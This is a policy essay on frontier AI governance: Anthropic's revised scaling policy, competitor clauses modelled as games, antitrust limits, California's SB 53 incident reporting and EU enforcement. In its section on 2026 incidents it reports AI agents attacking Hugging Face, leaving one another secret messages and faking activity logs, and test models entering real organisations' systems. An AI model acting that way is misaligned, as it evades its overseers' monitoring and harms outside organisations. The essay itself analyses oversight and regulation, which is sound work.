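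Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Unlike a model report, which describes one model, a Risk Report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic may conclude that the industry is imposing a high risk, and proceed partly because competitors' models would impose much of that risk anyway. In that case it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy requires external review only in narrow circumstances.

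Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case that misaligned models pose little danger on eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the limitations section, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Outsiders can dispute a particular claim in such a report, which is harder when a company only announces that a model belongs at a certain safety level.

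### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's assessment

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. The risk depends on what every frontier developer does. If one developer pauses while the others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

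Williams and Freund report a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This incentive probably mattered more as the tests became less conclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. A company should find it easier to be candid about a dangerous capability if there is no penalty for declaring it.

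At first Williams and Freund disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments because it would have been costly. Publicly reporting that the risk is too high and then releasing the model anyway would have less effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without copying the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

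They came to see the change more positively. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper but use an exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option. They thought an actual pause was unlikely, and they value Risk Reports because no other company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

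Their conclusion seems reasonable if a pause was unlikely. But the old policy could affect conduct without causing a pause, because staff who believed a missing safeguard would delay the next model had a strong argument for building the safeguard in time. By contrast, a missed roadmap goal only embarrasses the company, which can explain it in the next report.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would, and he credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break the old policy. His complaint is that people relied on that policy. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. When a sceptic wrote that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee,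 replied that the conditions were "very clear". Such assurances probably helped Anthropic recruit people who worried about AI risk.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that its policy always had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made this exception much wider. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Kaplan denied that version 3.0 was a U-turn.

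This defence has limits. The old exception applied only if a rival acted dangerously, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The new policy also lets Anthropic cross a threshold first in a close race, whereas the old exception allowed this only if a rival was about to cross it too. The old exception was in a footnote, while the opening sentence of version 2.2 described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

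Anthropic was entitled to amend its policy and followed its procedure for doing so, but it abandoned a commitment that its staff had encouraged outsiders to rely on. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, largely concedes this. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, he says that much of the first version, and many employees' statements about it, presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments, and that this showed poor judgement.

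Version 2.2 also claimed to help satisfy the Seoul commitments. Those include a promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, which is hard to reconcile with version 3.0. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it explains why, and that it explained this change at length. If so, the Seoul promise never required any company to stop developing or deploying such a model.

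### What three companies say about their rivals

Anthropic is not the only developer whose safeguards depend on what others do.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
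| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | It delays until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
| | All rivals with such models can make a strong case for safety | It matches or exceeds them, and delays until it can |
| | One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
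| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI confirms that a rival has developed or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Google may not adopt the framework's protocols itself |

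OpenAI's clause sets a useful floor, because a company that uses it to weaken its safeguards must still keep them stronger than its competitor's. Suppose two companies have such a clause and both start with safeguards of strength 10. One breaks its policy and drops to 5. The other may then drop to 6, but the first can't use the clause to go any lower, because it would have to stay above 6. The race to the bottom ends after one step, provided each company can measure the other's safeguards. Google's clause has no comparable floor, and it leaves unclear how many other developers have to fall short before Google would do the same.

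Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or if every relevant rival is demonstrably careful. This leaves a large gap, because neither condition holds in a close race among companies whose safeguards are uncertain, which is roughly the situation frontier developers are usually in. Even if Anthropic had a clear lead of four months, the required delay would be at most about four months. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

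Anthropic may have reached this point already. A "highly capable" model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Under Version 3.4, that threshold is met when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when AI has plausibly caused the rate of AI progress to double. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling that rate would mean growth of about 81-fold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (November 2026), an AI-written summary of other reports, stated that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It added that the wording in the company's stock market filing had changed from Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI development to Anthropic "has met" it.

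These claims are second-hand, but if they are right, the clauses in Anthropic's policy now apply to real decisions. Anthropic would have to decide whether it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. If it has neither, it can proceed.

### Two games

Economists use simple games to study choices like this. Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep an expensive safeguard or drop it. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both keep it and 2 if both drop it. A developer that keeps it while the other drops it gets 0, because it pays for the safeguard and falls behind, and its rival's model still endangers everyone. The two games below differ only in what a developer gets for dropping the safeguard while the other keeps it.

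| One developer's payoff | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | 4 | 0 |
| Drop, first game | 3 | 2 |
| Drop, second game | 5 | 2 |

In the first game, a developer that knows its rival is keeping the safeguard does best to keep it too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If it expects the rival to drop the safeguard, it does better to drop it too, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Both keeping it and both dropping it are stable outcomes, and the developers can end up with 2 each simply because neither trusts the other.

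Keeping the safeguard is better whenever the probability *p* that the rival keeps its own is above two-thirds, so complete certainty isn't necessary. On average, keeping it is worth 4*p*, and dropping it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Credible disclosure alone can therefore solve the problem in this game.

In the second game, good information about a rival isn't enough to sustain the safeguard. A developer that knows its rival is keeping the safeguard gets 5 by dropping it and only 4 by keeping it, so someone has to penalize dropping it. A penalty above 1 is enough if the rival keeps the safeguard, because it reduces the 5 to less than 4. The penalty has to exceed 2 to make keeping the safeguard the better choice even if the rival drops it.

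Penalties between 1 and 2 turn the second game into a version of the first. With a penalty *f*, keeping the safeguard is better if *p* is above 2 − *f*. If the penalty is 1.5, for example, a developer should keep its safeguard if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Disclosure and penalties therefore reinforce each other. Disclosure also makes violations easier to detect, which matters because a developer will weigh a penalty by its chance of incurring it. If it expects to escape detection three times out of four, a penalty of 4 deters it only as much as a certain penalty of 1.

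The games also show why a policy's starting point matters. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy started with strong safeguards and allowed weaker ones if rivals fell short. Version 3.4 starts with weaker commitments and promises stronger ones if rivals are careful. In the first game, two developers who both followed version 2.2's approach would keep the safeguard, while two who followed version 3.4's could each wait indefinitely for the other to go first.

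### Which game developers are in

Anthropic makes a collective-action argument that a developer who is careful alone falls behind and doesn't make the world safer. That is true in both games, but they differ in whether a company would still want to drop a safeguard if it knew that its rivals were keeping theirs.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes something like the first game, or an even more favourable one. He believes that responsible practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this anecdote being true, but the spread of safety frameworks fits it,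 although their content spread less well. Thomas, who defends the new policy, thinks precise commitments failed to become law partly because few other companies adopted them.

Other evidence suggests the second game. If AI that improves AI turns a short lead into a long one, being the only company to drop a safeguard could be worth far more than 5. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, chair of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of telling potential investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage. Even developers with good intentions may want to get ahead. Amodei acknowledges that his approach works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Someone who believes the world is safer with their own company in front will value the lead itself as well as the profits.

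Which game developers are in probably depends on the safeguard. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do, which suggests that it thinks they are worth having even if no rival has them. For such safeguards, the payoff for being the only developer to keep them is not really 0. Security against state-backed theft costs much more, and delaying a finished model might cost the most. Developers seem more likely to be in the second game for these two measures, which Anthropic also moved out of its unilateral commitments.

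Developers also play repeatedly. If a developer in the second game drops a safeguard, it gains 1 that round. If its rival retaliates by dropping the safeguard permanently, the developer loses 2 in every later round. It should keep the safeguard if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This condition is fairly easy to meet, but it assumes that the rival will notice and that many more rounds will follow. A company that expects the next model to decide the race has little reason to worry about retaliation.

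Trust is harder with more than two developers. Suppose one careless company is enough to leave all the careful ones with a payoff of 0. If a developer has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep the safeguard, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%. This is below the two-thirds threshold in the first game, so the developer should drop the safeguard even though it trusts each rival individually.

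### What rivals can learn, judge and do

Developers can learn quite a lot about a rival's released products by reading its model reports and trying to get around its filters. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results. But developers can't test the security of a rival's weights or see how it uses an unreleased model internally. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether its competitor clauses apply.

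Trade secrecy is one obstacle, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that publishes a training method therefore loses that protection for it. Anthropic reserves the right to redact Risk Reports to protect its technical methods, commercial information and contracts with others. It now discloses the existence of every redaction, but says that its explanations will often have to be very general. A rival would need some of the missing details to judge whether a safeguard works. Detailed descriptions of security would also help thieves. An independent reviewer who reads the full report and publishes only conclusions could give rivals some assurance without revealing the secrets.

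Rivals have the expertise to judge what they do see, but each has an incentive to judge the others' safeguards poor, because that excuses weakening its own. They also have no agreed standard. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should ideally govern all of them.

A company can respond to a rival by copying its safeguards, recruiting its staff, criticising it publicly, complaining to officials or reducing its own protections. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators employee-like access, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. That response was quick and useful, but it was to a public promise, which is much easier to observe than a safeguard.

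None of this is accountability in Bovens's sense, because developers do not owe their rivals an explanation. A rival can impose consequences, but it has reason to do so whenever that benefits its business, whether or not the other company behaved badly.

### The limits of competition law

Developers could solve both games by agreeing to keep their safeguards and to penalise anyone who doesn't, but competition law makes some such agreements risky. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to delay products or restrict output are at particular risk. An agreement may be unlawful even if its purpose is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because price competition would lead to unsafe work.

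Regulators have good reason to distrust rivals who coordinate on safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could likewise use a joint safety standard to agree that none of them needs to exceed it.

Companies can generally exchange safety research or help write a technical standard, especially if they keep prices and release plans out of the discussion. Each can also decide alone to match what a rival has published. This may be one reason the competitor clauses are separate statements of what each company would do. Even public statements carry some risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its rival to collude by explaining its pricing plans on a call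 with investors. A conditional promise about safeguards is much easier to defend, but one to delay releases is closer to the conduct that worries regulators.

A statute could remove most of this uncertainty by permitting particular forms of cooperation under supervision. It could also impose the safeguard on every company, so they wouldn't need to agree.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

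Such an accord could help in the first game, because companies that make the same promise on the same day have more reason to expect each other to keep it. An external auditor could make that expectation more credible. In the second game, the accord adds little unless companies face a serious penalty for breaking it. The most likely penalty is the displeasure of a president whose administration has already held back models made by two of the signatories. That could do a company serious harm, but nobody has written down what would trigger it.

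The measures seem unlikely to cause problems under competition law, since controls and audits don't restrict what a company sells. An agreement to slow down would be more likely to cause them, and the president's approval might not protect it. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices.

The follow-up has been modest. On 4 October, as Gizmodo reported, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which may be the oversight he had promised. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but it had committed to this before the accord. He now wants legislation on risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits on self-improving AI and a broader effort to control the pace of development. This partly answers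 Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic was not campaigning hard enough for regulation, and suggests that one of the accord's signatories does not expect voluntary promises to be enough.

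## What governments are told and when

Competitors learn little about how a developer uses its unreleased models or what goes wrong with them. Governments are supposed to learn more, because California and the European Union require developers to send them confidential reports. But when AI agents run by OpenAI attacked another company in July 2026, California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

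### From discovery to report

Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. The developer can file through a secure online portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is also open to the public. The law requires very little detail: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

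Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the attorney general can forward a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request.

A company can send the 24-hour alert for imminent risks to life to any suitable authority, such as the police. The statute makes the 15-day duty to report to Cal OES "subject to" the 24-hour one. It is therefore unclear whether a company that has alerted the police must still make the 15-day report, so a careful company would do both.

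The statute also doesn't define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. If an engineer notices strange activity on 1 June, the security team traces it to a model on 20 June, and lawyers decide on 1 July that it qualifies, the report could be due on 16 June, 5 July or 16 July, depending on which step counts as discovery.

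| Source of the duty | First report | If life is in imminent danger | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours | Cal OES; an appropriate authority in the urgent case |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No separate deadline | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
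| EU code of practice, for signatories | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | No separate deadline | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Under the European code, the time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The code also requires much more information than California does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report must include a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also look for incidents itself, for instance in press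 reports and research papers.

Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a developer may eventually have to describe the same event to several governments. To reduce this duplication, SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements, and a developer may then comply with that instead. A developer that chooses this option violates California law if it breaks the federal requirement. But the federal document need not require reports to California, so the state could accept federal reporting as compliance without receiving the reports.

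### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53's definition has four clauses, and an event has to fit only one of them.

| Clause, paraphrased | Must harm have occurred? | An event it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or bodily injury | Yes, to at least one person | A hostile state steals the weights but has not yet used them |
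| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes, probably to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of property | A cyberattack causes $900 million of damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Yes, to at least one person | An escaped agent damages only computers |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | A model deceives only outsiders |

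The deception clause also exempts tests designed to elicit deception. Without this exemption, developers would have to report deception they had deliberately elicited.

Some of these limits were added late. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), which called the bill "very light-touch", described amendments that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The reporting duty does not cover a theft of weights that causes only property damage, although the act's definition for deciding which employees get whistleblower protection does.

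The definition therefore gives the state little early warning, except about deceptive models. A report that weights have been stolen is most useful before the thief has hurt anyone. According to the Legislature's findings, incident reports were meant to help the government respond when dangerous capabilities "emerge".

### Three incidents in 2026

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press coverage date the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI made this public the next day, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), so the state knew by 21 July.

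Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told a state hearing on 10 August that the company had since reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) has the transcript.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
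| --- | --- | --- |
| When it happened | 11–13 July | In tests dating back to April |
| When the company identified it | 20 July | Late July |
| When those affected knew | By 16 July, before OpenAI did | After Anthropic's review; Guru said it notified them immediately |
| When the company told the public | 21 July | 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency |
| Duty to report under SB 53 | None, according to Cal OES | Apparently none |
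| Duty to report in Europe | Possibly, to the AI Office | Possibly, to the AI Office |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The injury clauses didn't apply because nobody had died or been hurt, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

The deception clause is harder to judge. Mission Local reports that METR's later investigation found agents leaving one another secret messages and faking parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one apparently wasn't.

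The remaining question is whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that the agents were trying to do well on a test and did nothing that came close to a catastrophe. But SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as a route to catastrophe, and about 700 agents took part in this one. An official could reasonably have decided either way. Snow gave his answer 16 days before METR published its findings, but Cal OES did not change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

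If the clause applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August. By then the incident had been public for two weeks, so a report might have added detail but would not have warned the state any sooner. But OpenAI has acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. A report about that activity could have reached the state before the attack, so it matters what counts as "discovering" an incident.

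Anthropic's cases fit SB 53 even less well. Guru blamed a miscommunication with an outside evaluator and said the models believed they were still inside the exercise. That doesn't seem to describe deception of the developer, and she reported no injuries. She also said one of the models was not a frontier model. If it falls outside the statute's definition too, the law would have encouraged but not required Anthropic to report that model's part in the incident.

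A wider definition alone would not have revealed these cases in April, because a deadline that starts on discovery has no effect until the company looks for incidents. Anthropic looked because OpenAI's incident was in the news. A developer that keeps poor logs or seldom reads them will have fewer incidents to report, and may appear safer than one that reviews 141,000 logs.

In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a third incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local says SB 53 did not cover this incident either, nor did it cover further cases at Meta. New York's law was not yet in force.

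European law may well have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the attack was such a breach, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July. OpenAI could reply that the attack caused no harm that counts as serious under the AI Act. It could also argue that European duties apply only to models on the European market, and that one of the two models was an unreleased prototype. That second argument is weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that summer. In July the Commission could not yet fine companies for missed reports, because its enforcement powers began in August.

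If a developer's model attacks an organisation, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell that organisation. Data-breach laws mostly require whoever held the data to notify others, which they can do only once they know about the breach.

### How much wider should the definition be?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress, but his argument is good. SB 1047 would have required developers to report models acting autonomously without a user's request, and critical failures of their controls, whether or not anyone was hurt. But an incident was reportable only if it had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that too.

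The conduct that OpenAI wants developers to monitor for, according to Engadget, could also trigger reports. This trigger would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases, but not an agent that escaped from its test environment and then did nothing else.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) goes further and counts events that "did or could have caused harm". This definition is better for a government trying to learn before a catastrophe happens, but it would produce many more reports, since almost any failed safeguard could have caused harm under slightly different conditions. A short list of reportable near misses might work better, because a company could apply it without having to judge how close an event came to killing 50 people. The list could include any unauthorised entry into an outside system, any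 theft of weights and any successful tampering with monitoring.

Newsom's November recommendations would expand incident reporting and require developers to have verified plans for containing a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News.

### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

Under SB 53, the state also receives information about models before their release. Every three months, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer can choose a different "reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish these assessments. In another legislative transcript from CalMatters, Wiener explains that companies will instead send them to Cal OES confidentially, because they concern models that the public can't yet use.

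There are good reasons for secrecy. A frank account of how a model might get around its developer's controls could help an attacker, and a company that expects its account to be published will probably write less.

The state can't do much with the summaries of internal risk. The statute requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but not the summaries. The clause that lets officials forward reports to the Legislature or the federal government covers incident and whistleblower reports, but not the summaries. Cal OES has to restrict access to them to staff with a specific need to know, and its annual report covers only incidents. Nothing in the act lets Cal OES demand the full assessment behind a summary.

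The summaries also arrive slowly for models that change quickly. If a company assesses a danger in early January and files at the end of March, the state will read about it nearly three months after the assessment. The summary also covers only what the company assessed, so OpenAI's irregular activity in May would have appeared in one only if somebody at OpenAI had already treated it as a possible catastrophic risk.

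Legislators can't easily tell whether any of this is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her committee held a separate hearing on the law's results on 27 October, according to its *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

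### What Brussels can demand

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, or after it learns that the model will. Signatories to the code must send the AI Office their report on each model by the time they put the model on the European market. In some circumstances, they can send it up to 15 business days later if they provide an interim report.

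On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to require information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. In serious cases it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

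The Commission used the first of these powers within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It asked about safety, security and how they trained their models.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). *More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections* reports that the Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but did not say whether either had received a formal request. The difference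 matters because a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a formal request, but is freer to choose what it says in an informal conversation.

A dispute earlier in the year shows why the Commission wanted these powers. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access voluntarily while Anthropic was under pressure to provide access to its Mythos model. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said that after August the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

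### Government testing before release

Britain and the United States rely on specialist institutes that test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both have tested models before release, mainly for capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for ways around safeguards.

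Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute has a statutory right to access a model. CAISI's access began with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, which covered major new models before and after release. The British institute also depends on developers' cooperation. A company can choose which version to hand over, when, and how long testers get with it. It can also refuse access altogether, though that might hurt it politically.

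The institutes can tell the developer about a bad result, brief other officials or publish their findings. Telling the developer sometimes works well. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in an OpenAI product, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Developers have good reason to listen when a problem is easy to fix and would embarrass them later if they left it unfixed.

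In 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The US institute used publicly known methods to get around most of the safeguards it tested. The institutes published these findings in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Neither institute could have ordered a delay, whether or not one would have been justified.

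The White House has held back models by other means, as ARI reported in its account of the Mythos-class restrictions. CAISI's results may therefore have more influence than its legal powers suggest, but how much depends on who is president and what he thinks of the company.

OpenAI (2025) suggested in a letter to California that the state treat a developer as compliant with its law if the developer had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. Legislators adopted only a much narrower provision on equivalent federal incident reporting. That was sensible, because an agreement to let a federal agency test a model doesn't require the developer to tell California what happened if the model later escapes from a test.

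### Can officials act on what they learn?

*Trust but Verify*, the November report on California by Ziosi and her co-authors, says SB 53's approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. That seems to overstate the role of Cal OES, which can receive and review reports but has no power under the act to inspect a company, question its staff or test a model. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, and has used them against OpenAI, but subpoenas are usually issued when an office already suspects a problem.

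Verification would also take a lot of work. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that outside specialists were helping the company go through billions of agent actions from the Hugging Face incident. An official with only a short and plain statement has little chance of noticing what the company missed or left out. Ziosi and her co-authors list sorting incident reports among the decisions the state still has to make.

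Cal OES's reporting page doesn't give the number of reports received or staff assigned to them. Cal OES's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no reports filed so far.

Even a competent official who received an alarming report would have few options under SB 53. ARI objected in 2025 that the law had no emergency response mechanism. Cal OES could warn other agencies, and the attorney general could sue if the developer had broken the law. But if the developer had reported on time and followed its own framework, SB 53 would not let anyone stop it from using the model.

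The European Commission has the powers that California lacks, so its weakness is more likely to be staffing. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, although the EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support. If more than 30 companies answer at length, the office will have little more than one safety specialist per company, and those specialists also have to read model reports and incident reports. Forty people could examine the five or six most important developers fairly closely, but probably not all 30, so which answers the Commission pursues will matter more than how many requests it sent.

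California's January report may include very few incidents, or none. That could mean developers had few serious incidents, didn't look for them, or had incidents that fell outside the definition, as the attack on Hugging Face already had. The report will contain only anonymised totals, so legislators will need to ask Cal OES which explanation is right, and Cal OES may not know.

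## What the public is told and what it can do with it

The public can't read the incident reports or quarterly summaries that developers send to California. It has to judge developers mainly by what they publish: safety frameworks, Anthropic's Risk Reports, and a model report for each new release.

### What the law requires in a model report

Under SB 53, every frontier developer that releases a new frontier model must publish its own web address and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework.

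A company could probably meet these requirements, as AGORA reproduces them, in two or three pages. It doesn't have to publish benchmark scores, describe the training data or say how much computing power it used. The duty applies only when a company makes a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report, however capable it is. The duty also doesn't apply when a company shares a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it.

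Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must justify redactions but not omissions. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 dangerous biology requests to its filter and 40 get through. If it publishes a table of results with the 40 blacked out, it has to explain why. If it writes only that the filter "blocked the large majority of requests", it doesn't have to explain why it left the figure out, provided the summary isn't misleading.

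### What a reader can check

In practice the leading companies publish far more than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, is more than 200 pages long. It includes scores on coding, mathematics and image tests, and measures how often the model helps with harmful requests or obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. It also assesses whether the model deceives or sabotages its users, and reports the tests on biological weapons and automated AI research that the company's policy called for.

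Readers can check some of this fairly easily. Many of the benchmarks are public, so anyone willing to pay for access to the model can rerun them. According to the card's list of changes, Anthropic corrected small errors within days, including a benchmark score that it lowered from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also corrected its description of an earlier commitment. The commitment applied to future "frontier models" more capable than Opus 4.5, not to all such models. A careful reader could have found that mistake by comparing the two cards.

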